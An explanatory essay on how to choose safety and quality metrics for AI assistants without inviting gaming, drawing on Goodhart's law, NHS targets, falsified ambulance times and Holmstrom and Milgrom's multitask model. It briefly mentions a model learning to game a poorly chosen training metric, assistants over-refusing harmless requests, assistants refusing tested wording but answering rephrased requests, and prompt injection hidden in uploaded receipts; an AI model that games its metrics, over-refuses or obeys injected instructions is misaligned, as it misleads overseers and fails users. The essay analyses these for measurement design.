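# Choosing safety metrics for deployed AI assistants without inviting new gaming

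## What do safety metrics for AI assistants measure, and what counts as gaming them?

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks such as paying a claim or changing a booking. The companies that run them track safety and quality with a handful of metrics, which are rates, counts and other figures that describe how a service or an assistant performs. Nearly all of these metrics are proxies. The company cares about harm, or about whether people got help, but measures something easier to count. Hospitals and ambulance services have worked under such metrics for decades, and researchers there have documented how managers improved the figure without improving the service, which is usually called gaming.

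### Seven figures on a dashboard

An imaginary health insurer has an assistant on its website that explains coverage, books appointments, pays small claims and sometimes receives messages from people in despair. Its operator might track seven metrics.

The refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that the assistant declines, and it is a proxy for caution. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* calls it the "reject rate" and defines it as rejected queries divided by all queries, so the score depends heavily on which requests are in the set. If 200 of 1,000 test requests are harmful, an assistant that declines exactly those 200 scores 20%, and so does one that answers every harmful request and declines 200 harmless ones. The over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the assistant declines, distinguishes these two assistants and is a proxy for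 needless unhelpfulness. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that lead to a harmful answer or action. It is a proxy for resistance to deliberate misuse, including "prompt injection", where an attacker hides instructions in material the assistant reads, such as an uploaded receipt.

These rates can move in different directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. It gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, yet was the company's most robust model so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic found the opposite pattern for Claude Sonnet 5 in cyber-related coding tests, where it refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous model but also over-refused more.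 A model can also do well on both measures. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

The deflection rate is the share of customer contacts that never reach a human agent. Support departments take a higher rate to mean that more questions were settled without staff and more money was saved, but the rate also rises when customers give up and leave, as the chatbot vendor Unless points out in *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?* The resolution rate, the share of contacts that end with the user's problem solved, is closer to what customers want but harder to measure. In *Good Bot, Bad Bot*, Richter (2026), an executive at the telephony company NFON, treats solving the issue the first time as the real test.

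An escalation count is the number of cases the assistant passes to a human, a crisis service or an authority, and it serves as a proxy for danger noticed in time. Escalation routes vary. For example, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a "trusted contact" feature for adult users of ChatGPT.

Prevalence is the share of conversations or users with a given problem. The company estimates it from a sample, as a proxy for how much trouble occurs in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Four months later, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them would be about 1.35 million people.

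When an event is rare, a small change in how it is measured can look like progress. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are at risk, and a hypothetical detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag 135 people correctly and about 500 by mistake, for an apparent prevalence of 0.63%. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.4%, the apparent prevalence drops to 0.53%, even though nobody's condition has changed. That drop isn't gaming, but it would look the same on a chart. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in measuring rare events and warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

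Refusal, over-refusal and attack success rates usually come from test sets, while deflection, escalation and prevalence are measured in live use. Results from one cannot be converted into results for the other. In OpenAI's tests, an updated model complied with the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to provoke failures, so the remaining 9% does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

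Evaluators can choose how to count refusals. Claude Fable 5 hands some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of answering them itself. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in its scores. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

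### When a metric becomes a target

People have little reason to distort a number that they only look at. *Public Service Management by Numbers* (Hood, 2007) distinguishes three uses of numbers in government: targets, which set a minimum level of performance; rankings, which compare one unit with another; and "intelligence", which gives background information to managers, policymakers or users. According to Business of Government (2013), which summarises a later article by Hood, supporters of targets say that they give powerful incentives to improve. Supporters of intelligence say that it avoids the distortions that targets and rankings produce, but critics reply that managers can ignore it. Hood argued that the effect depends on the organisation, and that targets work better where there is a clear hierarchy and a shared purpose.

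Targets matter for gaming because they attach consequences to missing a required level. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes how the countries of the UK shared a target of reaching 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but only England tied it to published star ratings and managers' jobs. Similarly, an over-refusal rate in an AI developer's test report is background information for most readers, but it becomes a target once a launch date, a bonus or a contract payment depends on it.

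### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the best-known warning about targets, comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, presented it at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper as containing the first reference to the law. Goodhart (2006) repeats the wording that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

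Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, trace Goodhart's law to the failure of Britain's money-supply targets in the 1980s. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls an earlier origin. Around 1970 the Bank of England estimated how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates. It found a fairly stable relationship for £M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, and used this as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank credit in 1971. The relationship broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the rule change, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better rates. At one point some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it straight away. Goodhart also noticed that in most developed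 countries the measure that broke down worst was almost always the central bank's preferred indicator.

In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government centred its financial strategy on a target for £M3, a measure of the money supply, although the Bank of England had warned that £M3 was too unreliable a guide for this. After the government removed a restriction on deposits in 1980, £M3 rose by nearly 5% in a month, more than double the Bank's forecast. The government missed its target badly, yet inflation fell at almost exactly the pace it had wanted. An assistant that misses a safety target may likewise still be achieving the target's purpose.

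Goodhart's law covers any case in which a proxy stops serving its purpose under pressure, even if nobody falsifies anything and everyone responds sensibly to new rules. Goodhart called the law a jocular footnote. The best-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (*Goodhart's law*, 2018).

### Three kinds of gaming, and two kinds of indicator

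Gaming a metric means improving the reported number without improving what it stands for, or while harming it. Bevan and Hood describe three forms of gaming, drawn from studies of Soviet industry, which ran on production targets for about sixty years.

- A threshold effect is performance crowding just on the passing side of a cut-off. If the insurer requires an over-refusal rate below 3%, a team that has reached 1% can let it drift back to 2.9%.
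- A ratchet effect is holding back performance because next year's target will build on this year's result. A prudent Soviet factory director would beat the plan by 5% and never by 25%, and a support team that could resolve 80% of contacts has the same reason to stop at 72%.
- Output distortion is meeting a target at the expense of unmeasured work, or by altering what goes on record. The insurer could raise its deflection rate by burying its telephone number.

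Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. If the insurer bases each team's target on that team's past results, to discourage teams from drifting back to a common cut-off, it strengthens the ratchet effect. If it sets the same target for every team, to remove the ratchet effect, it strengthens the threshold effect. Rankings avoid both problems, according to Business of Government, but remain open to output distortion, as when schools teach to the test.

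The room for gaming depends partly on how good the indicator is. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials" and "tin openers". A dial is a sound measure that a manager can read directly, while a tin opener is an imperfect measure that can raise false alarms and miss cases, and should be used to start an inquiry. Their companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, gives waiting times as an example of a dial and mortality as an example of a tin opener, and adds an even larger group of things for which no usable data exist. Managing by targets therefore assumes that whatever has no measure can safely be left out, and that the available measures are good enough to base rewards and penalties on.

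Bevan and Hood were writing about hospitals, so applying their categories to an assistant's metrics is an analogy. The attack success rate is close to a dial for the exact attacks in the test, but only a tin opener for attacks that nobody has written yet. The escalation count looks like a tin opener. A rise from 40 cases a week to 60 could mean more customers in crisis, better detection or an assistant that now escalates too readily, and someone has to read the cases to find out which. Whether a user came to harm a week after the conversation will mostly fall in the group without data.

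### Four situations behind one good result

Suppose the insurer sets two targets. The assistant must refuse at least 99% of harmful test requests, and at least 70% of contacts must end without a human agent. Both targets are reported as met. Bevan and Hood list four situations that could produce such a report, and argue that those in charge cannot tell which one they are in unless they already know how inclined the people being measured are to game the targets. The table applies the list to the insurer.

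| Situation | Refusal target reported as met | Deflection target reported as met |
|---|---|---|
| All is well | The assistant declines harmful requests in the test and in real use, and still helps everyone else | Most customers get a correct answer without waiting for staff, and the rest reach a person easily |
| Unmeasured work has suffered | The assistant declines harmful requests, and now also turns away parents asking about signs of poisoning | Routine questions go well, but the insurer has run down the team that took calls from distressed customers |
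| The team hit the number and missed the purpose | The assistant declines the wording in the test and answers the same request in other words | Customers cannot find a way to reach a person, and give up |
| Someone manipulated the data | Staff struck failed test requests from the set as "ambiguous" before calculating the rate | Staff logged transfers to a human as closed chats, so that a true rate of 60% became 72% |

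Detecting neglected work requires measuring that work, for example with the over-refusal rate. Testing the assistant with newly worded requests, or calling a sample of customers, would show whether it meets the metric but misses the metric's purpose. Detecting manipulation requires an independent audit of the records behind the metric. Measuring the same number more precisely would not help much with these problems.

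### Who is in a position to game

Bevan and Hood sort people who are subject to a target into four groups by motive. "Saints" volunteer their own failures, and "honest triers" neither advertise nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the aims of those who set the target but will game it given a reason and an opportunity, while "rational maniacs" reject the aims and manipulate data to conceal what they do. Bevan and Hood worry most that honest people will learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and begin to game as well. At least four parties have an opportunity to game an AI assistant's safety metrics.

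A model's developer chooses what to test and what to publish. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September 2026 system card in-house. It decided case by case whether to test the model with or without extra safeguards, and stated its choice each time. It has also fixed some faults outside the model. When Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic dealt with the problem largely by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, on its own website. An insurer that builds on the same model with its own system prompt may not benefit from that change. None of this is evidence of gaming, but readers need to know which configuration a score belongs to.

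A product team inside the insurer has more everyday control. It decides when a chat counts as closed, how visible the option to reach a person is, and what confidence threshold the assistant must meet before escalating. The team's managers may judge it on the results of those decisions.

Outside vendors can have a direct commercial stake in a high deflection rate. *The ROI of AI in customer support*, published by the vendor Unless, calculates a client's yearly savings by multiplying its monthly tickets by the vendor's published deflection rate of 78%, the cost of a ticket, and twelve. For a company with 10,000 tickets a month at £5 each, every extra percentage point of deflection adds £6,000 to the projected yearly savings. The formula does not account for customers who gave up.

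The model itself can also learn to game a metric during training, if the score that developers reward is a poor stand-in for the behaviour they want. The comparison with hospital managers is loose here, because a manager has to know about a target to game it, whereas training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, even if the model doesn't represent the target.

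## How were public-service targets gamed, and did they still do good?

From 2001 to 2005, England's National Health Service (NHS) rated its organisations from zero to three stars each year and published the results. The ratings initially covered acute hospitals, added ambulance services in 2002, and covered about 600 organisations by the mid-2000s. According to Bevan and Hood, each rating was based on about 50 targets and indicators, but depended largely on a few "key targets", especially those for waiting times.

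Managers had a lot to lose. In the first year, 12 hospitals got no stars. The health secretary called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun*, which had a circulation of over three million, ran a two-page spread on the bosses of nine hospitals with no stars. Gwyn Bevan and Richard Hamblin's *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* also cites interviews with staff at one such hospital, where nurses asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Three-star organisations got public praise and more freedom from inspection.

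### The eight-minute ambulance target

The target required English ambulance services to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. A service that reached at least 65% but less than 75% received two penalty points. A service below 65% received six, enough on their own for a rating of zero stars.

The ambulance response-time target had a medical rationale. Bevan and Hamblin cite an analysis by Pell and colleagues of cardiac arrests in Scotland, in which only 6% of the patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. Pell and colleagues estimated that 8% would have survived if crews had arrived within eight minutes, and 10% if they had arrived within five. Officials justified the target by saying it could save as many as 1,800 lives a year.

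Each ambulance service decided for itself which calls were life-threatening, or "category A". Some put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in this category and others more than 50%, and the wide variation lasted from 2001 to 2005. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if they expected an ambulance to reach it in time, or changed the category afterwards. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found hard evidence of this only once. The variation shows how much room services had to game the target, but not how many did so. By analogy, an AI assistant's operator has similar room if it decides which test requests count as harmful.

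Some responses to the target involved no false records. Services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more calls within eight minutes. More patients got a fast response, but people in rural areas waited longer. A second key target limited this somewhat by requiring services to reach 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 in rural ones. Staff also complained that a crew that saved a patient but took 8.01 minutes to arrive counted as having failed.

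Other ambulance services changed their recorded response times. Inspectors found that one had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to make them shorter, mainly because staff felt under pressure to record the right answer. The Commission then reanalysed data from every ambulance service in England and found such corrections in about a third.

### How inspectors detected the altered times

The Commission first plotted the number of category A calls each service had reached at each response time. Distance and traffic vary continuously, so there should be no abrupt change at eight minutes. In an accurate log, the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer, with some random unevenness. Many logs fit this pattern, but others had a step, a bulge or a tall spike at eight minutes, followed by a sudden drop.

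One service's recorded times had a spike at every whole minute. The Commission put this down to poor record-keeping, because staff had entered many of the times by hand and rounded them to the nearest minute. Inspectors avoided mistaking this rounding for gaming because they looked at the whole distribution, not just the cut-off.

Where there was a clear break at eight minutes, the Commission tested whether chance could explain it. It fitted a regression line to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00, giving more weight to times with more calls, and used the line to predict the number of calls between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the cases where inspectors judged the break significant, the recorded number fell outside the 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the true count 95 times in 100 if the pattern continued.

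Suppose an honest service logs 50 calls in the first ten seconds after seven minutes, 49 in the next ten, and so on down to 45 just before eight minutes. A line fitted to these counts predicts 44, 43, 42, 41, 40 and 39 calls for the next six intervals, or 249 in total, and the actual total should be close to that. If staff record 90 of those calls as under eight minutes, only 159 remain after the cut-off. The 90 extra calls just before the cut-off also tilt the fitted line upwards, so the prediction rises above 249 and the gap between predicted and logged calls is more than 90. The test is therefore good at showing that something is wrong, but the gap overstates how many calls staff altered.

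The test also misses gaming that leaves the curve smooth. A service that started every clock 30 seconds late would shift its whole distribution of response times to the left without producing a spike. Bevan and Hamblin were more troubled by the loose definitions of category A, and of when the clock started and stopped, than by the altered times. Inspectors needed a separate time for every call to run the test. An assistant's operator could apply a similar test to a log of how long customers waited for a human agent, but not to a refusal rate published as a single percentage, because it has no distribution to inspect.

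The practice continued after it was exposed. In 2006, after whistleblowers at one service contacted the NHS's counter-fraud staff, a government audit found that six of the 31 English services had failed to record response times accurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's category afterward to fit the time achieved. A year later, auditors reported that control-room staff at the former Wiltshire service had manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The Commission had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the service had changed its leadership at least twice since.

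Bevan and Hood describe an "audit hole", in which much of the data came from the organisations being assessed and nobody checked it systematically. They suggest a suspicious reading, that people at the centre of government preferred not to check because they also benefited from good figures. Soviet supervisors had knowingly allowed gaming for the same reason.

### Four hours in the emergency department

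Hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Official figures show that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, although more people were coming in. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

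Part of the improvement lasted only while the government was measuring performance. In surveys by the British Medical Association, doctors reported that hospitals widely brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that period. Patients who came in then may well have had faster care, but their experience was a poor guide to the rest of the year.

Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This helped the hospitals meet their own target but tied up ambulances that other patients needed, which made the eight-minute target harder to meet. A related target required hospitals to give patients a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission. To meet it, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

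In 2004/05 hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been dealt with that quickly. Gaming need not explain all of the 19-point gap. Patients may have misremembered how long they waited or counted from a different moment, and the National Audit Office found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded time, with some computer systems over ten years old. The survey also gives some evidence in favor of the target, because the share of patients reporting a stay of under four hours had risen from 69% two years earlier.

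Hospitals also misreported their waiting lists for planned care. The National Audit Office found in 2001 that nine trusts, the local organisations that run NHS hospitals, had inappropriately adjusted their lists. The changes affected nearly 6,000 patient records and ranged from junior staff following incorrect procedures to apparently deliberate manipulation. Outside pressure brought five of the nine cases to light, and the trusts identified the other four. In 2002 another public auditor, the Audit Commission, spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. From studies like these, Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed their targets at 7% to 33%, but they stress that the evidence emerged haphazardly and doesn't allow an accurate estimate.

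### The eye hospital in Bristol

The clearest harm to patients occurred at Bristol Eye Hospital, where managers met a target without falsifying figures. The hospital had a target for how long new patients waited for a first appointment but none for follow-up appointments, and managers met it by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. Eye patients often need repeated checks because a condition that is stable one month can damage their sight the next.

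Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee made the case public in 2003 in *On target?*. *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (Public Finance, 2003) reports that 25 people went blind or lost some of their sight. Bevan and Hood add that this happened over two years and that the number, taken from the hospital's clinical incident forms, is probably too low. Auditing the waiting-time figures would not have revealed the problem, since those figures could be accurate. The evidence came from a separate record of harm to patients.

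The committee's chair, Tony Wright, later apologised in Parliament to the hospital's medical director. He complained that the press had inflated the number of victims from tens to hundreds and then to thousands, and that this had made a balanced discussion of targets very difficult (Hansard, 2004).

### Teachers who changed the answers

Gaming also occurs outside health care and outside Britain. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators on standardised tests occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's public elementary school classrooms each year. Their data included every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, along with the pupils' earlier and later scores.

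Until 1996 the scores served mainly to show teachers and parents how a child was getting on. The city then made them targets. It began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and those schools could then be closed and their staff dismissed or reassigned. It also stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise, or a fall, the next year, since cheating raises scores without giving pupils knowledge they can carry forward. They ranked each class's gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest), then added the square of this year's rank to the square of one minus next year's rank. A class in the middle both times scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A class that ranks 0.98 this year and 0.05 the next scores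 about 1.86, close to the maximum of 2.

The second sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt combined four measures of this:

- how unlikely it was that the most unusual block of identical answers in the class had arisen by chance
- how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test
- whether the answers matched far more closely on some questions than on others
- whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones

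Suspicious answers and a large rise and fall in scores can each occur without cheating, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how often the two would occur together innocently. Among the roughly three-quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, the share with a large rise and fall in scores increased only slightly as the answers became more suspicious. They extended this trend to the classes with the most suspicious answers, where the actual share was much higher, and took the excess as their estimate of cheating. Depending on the cut-offs, they estimated that between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of four tests in a given year.

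These estimates are probably too low. When Jacob and Levitt simulated a teacher who corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, their method caught only 4% of cases. With six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60%. But it wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes in which a good teacher had honestly achieved gains of the same size, and none of the artificial classes made up of randomly chosen pupils.

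The Chicago school system then allowed a stronger check. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how the two economists helped select 117 classrooms for a retest in spring 2002, a few weeks after the original test. Specially trained staff ran the retest and guarded the answer sheets closely. The table shows the reading results, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

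| Classrooms | Gain from 2001 to the original 2002 test | Change from the original test to the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without unusually large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

When retested a few weeks later, the classes with the most suspicious results had lost more than a year's progress. Pupils may have tried less hard on a retest that didn't count, but this can't explain why classes with honest-looking gains kept them. Maths results were similar but less clear-cut. The school system used the retests to open investigations into 29 classrooms.

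Cheating was also more common where pressure or opportunity was greater. After 1996 it rose sharply in low-achieving classes, where probation was a real danger, but not in average or high-achieving ones. The threat alone seems to have been enough, because the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the period. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of answers.

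### What the targets achieved

Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the improvement in ambulance response times was real, despite the gaming. In the year before star ratings reached the ambulance services, only three in England met the eight-minute target, and the worst, London, reached 42% of category A calls in time. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 services met the target and the lowest figure was 68%. The Commission for Health Improvement estimated that the most dramatic corrections to response times had raised a service's reported performance by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999.

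That conclusion is reasonable, but the 6% covers only the altered times, not whatever services gained by choosing which calls to put in category A or by starting the clock late. But some of the improvement has a visible cause. In Essex, for example, new managers bought vehicles, improved staffing and developed out-of-hours care.

Wales is the best comparison with England among the UK countries without star ratings, because its ambulance target had the same deadline, 2001. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and the service missed those too. It spent more per person than rural English services and performed worse. Scotland also reached less than 60% of category A calls in time, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06, but both had set later deadlines.

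Waiting lists followed the same pattern. At the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for planned admission, compared with 10% of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

A comparison of countries cannot isolate the effect of the penalties. Bevan and Hamblin cite work by Alvarez-Rosete and colleagues that rules out overall funding as the cause of the differences within the UK, but they also quote a study of waiting times in five countries that linked England's success to major funding increases as well as to ambitious targets and rigorous management. They also cannot say how much of that success was due to public embarrassment and how much to the threat of dismissal.

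An experiment in Wisconsin by Judith Hibbard and colleagues suggests that embarrassment alone can motivate hospitals to improve. Some hospitals had their quality ranking published, others received theirs privately, and a third group got no report. Hospitals in the public group made significantly greater efforts to improve, although their share of patients did not change significantly. Their managers were worried about reputation. This suggests a dilemma for anyone designing a metric, because the consequences that make people take it seriously also give them a reason to game it.

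The improvement in England was also narrow. Star ratings had no target for reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, and performance on that measure hardly changed. Even for category A calls, the official figures measured response times, not survival, so they could not show whether the promised 1,800 lives had been saved.

### Did the four-hour target save lives?

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimate that the four-hour target for emergency departments cut affected patients' time there by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. A 2018 version of the paper estimated a 19-minute reduction and the same fall in mortality.

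The three economists had no English hospitals without the target to use as a comparison, and no systematic records of waiting times from before it took effect in 2004. So they used "bunching", a method developed to study responses to tax thresholds, which estimates a cut-off's effect from how cases cluster there. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), a full working version with the same headline figures, applies it to 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the target was 95%, and hospitals that missed it in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

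Gruber and colleagues started with the number of patients who left in each ten-minute interval after arrival. More than 10% left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour mark, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies summary *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020). The researchers set aside the intervals between 180 and 400 minutes, where the target seemed to influence departures, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. They used the curve to estimate when patients in that range would have left without the target. They chose the upper limit of 400 minutes so that the number of extra departures before four hours, compared with the curve, equalled the number missing afterwards. They estimate that the target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for patients in that range, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have left after four hours but instead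 left before.

Measuring the effect on deaths requires adjusting for the mix of patients, because sicker patients tend to stay longer. If hospitals hurry some of them out just before four hours, the patients leaving then will be sicker on average, even if nobody's treatment changes. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated how many admissions and deaths there would have been among this new mix of patients without the target, and attributed the remaining difference to the target. Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower, which is the 14% reduction. By one year the reduction had shrunk to about 3%, which IFS estimates as about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

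The target also distorted medical decisions. Hospital admissions rose by about 12%, but the extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or length of stay. Many patients seem to have been admitted to meet the target, and the extra admissions helped raise the average cost per patient by about 5%.

Gruber and colleagues argue that faster care, rather than the extra admissions, saved the lives. Waiting times and mortality fell more for patients with more severe diagnoses, but their admissions rose no more than other patients' did. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but reduced mortality by about as much. Patients with sepsis, strokes and other time-sensitive conditions benefited most, and the target had no effect for several cancers.

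A spike at a cut-off can therefore reflect altered records or a real change in when work gets done. In the ambulance logs, it often meant that staff had altered the times. In the emergency departments, Gruber and colleagues estimate that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. They also found matching jumps in admissions and costs, which are hard to explain if only the recorded times had changed. Most of these patients really did leave sooner. Staff were finishing their work just before the cut-off, and many patients benefited.

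The mortality estimate assumes that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours, for instance by drawing staff away from them. It also assumes that the patients whom hospitals hurried were similar to those who stayed beyond four hours. Gruber and colleagues tested both assumptions, and the results mostly supported them. The hurried patients had somewhat worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate.

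The study cannot show the effect of the whole policy. It compares hospitals under the target with the same hospitals, staff and computer systems without the four-hour cut-off. The estimate therefore leaves out the costs and benefits of reorganising departments around the target, which hospitals had been doing since 2004. It also excludes harm to people outside the department, such as patients whose operations were cancelled or callers waiting for ambulances that were queuing outside the hospital.

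It also covers years in which most hospitals were meeting the target. By December 2019 the share of patients who left within four hours had fallen to 79.8%, and the government was considering replacing the target. The IFS argued that the target worked well for patients "at least when hospitals are broadly meeting the standard".

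## Why does rewarding one measure weaken what is left unmeasured?

The cancelled follow-up appointments at Bristol Eye Hospital illustrate a trade-off that economists had modelled about a decade earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them.

One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples was a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the test measures basic skills well and teachers respond strongly to pay.

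In the model, putting more effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into the other, for instance because both use the same working day. Rewarding the measured task therefore leads the worker to do more of it and less of the unmeasured one. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by rewarding competing tasks less, but only the second is possible if nobody can measure the task.

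### A worked example

Suppose a team at the imaginary insurer has two jobs. It lowers the assistant's attack success rate, which management measures, and it improves how the assistant treats distressed customers, which nobody measures. Call the effort on these jobs t₁ and t₂, and let the cost of effort to the team be

C = (t₁² + t₂²)/2 + 0.5·t₁·t₂

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort on a job costs more than the last. The final term links the two jobs, since each unit of t₁ adds 0.5 to the cost of a further unit of t₂. The team also cares about both jobs for their own sake, with a weight of 3 on each, and management pays a reward of a for each unit of t₁. The team then chooses the efforts that maximise

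3t₁ + 3t₂ + a·t₁ − C

At the best choice, a little more effort on either job brings exactly as much benefit as it costs:

3 + a = t₁ + 0.5·t₂

3 = t₂ + 0.5·t₁

The second equation gives t₂ = 3 − 0.5·t₁. Putting this into the first gives 3 + a = 0.75·t₁ + 1.5, and therefore

t₁ = 2 + (4/3)·a and t₂ = 2 − (2/3)·a

| | No reward | Reward of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the measured job (t₁) | 2 | 4 |
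| Effort on the unmeasured job (t₂) | 2 | 1 |
| Total value if the jobs matter equally (t₁ + t₂) | 4 | 5 |
| Total value if the unmeasured job matters three times as much (t₁ + 3t₂) | 8 | 7 |

Measured effort doubles whether the company gains or loses, so management cannot use the metric to tell which happened. The company breaks even when the unmeasured job matters exactly twice as much as the measured one.

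These totals leave out the cost of the effort, which rises from 6 to 10.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward includes it. If the metric has no random error, the formula is

a = B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of each task. C₁₂ is the extra cost that effort on one task adds to the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task's cost rises. In the example, C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. If the tasks matter equally, the best reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a reward of 1.5 is too strong even though it increases total value. If the unmeasured task matters twice as much, the best reward is zero. If it matters three times as much, the best reward is −0.5, so the employer should slightly discourage the measured task. Random error in the metric pushes the best reward closer to zero, because workers who dislike risk want compensation for pay that depends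 on luck.

### When weak rewards are best

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any reward for the measured task does harm. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is courteous or careful about details. The case assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and can shift effort freely between punctuality and care, and that the job is worthless if done with no care. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the effort away from care, so the best contract pays a fixed price.

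That result depends on extreme assumptions, but the general conclusion requires only that the tasks compete for effort. The harder it is to measure important work, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. The insurer could reward one group for blocking prompt injections and pay another group a fixed salary to review conversations with distressed customers.

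### Does the model fit a team that runs an assistant?

The model's main prediction reverses if the two jobs help each other. If the linking term in the example changes from +0.5 to −0.5, a reward of 1.5 raises the efforts from 6 and 6 to 8 and 7. Some safety work is probably like this. A team that teaches the assistant to tell harmful requests from harmless ones can lower both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate, whereas a team that blocks every message containing the word "overdose" lowers the first but raises the second. Management should find out how the team plans to improve a metric before rewarding it.

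The example also assumes that the team cares about distressed customers without being paid to. That seems plausible for many employees but less so for an outside vendor. If the vendor cares about neither job for its own sake, it does no unmeasured work with or without the reward, so weakening the reward would not help. The insurer would have to inspect that work or give it to someone else.

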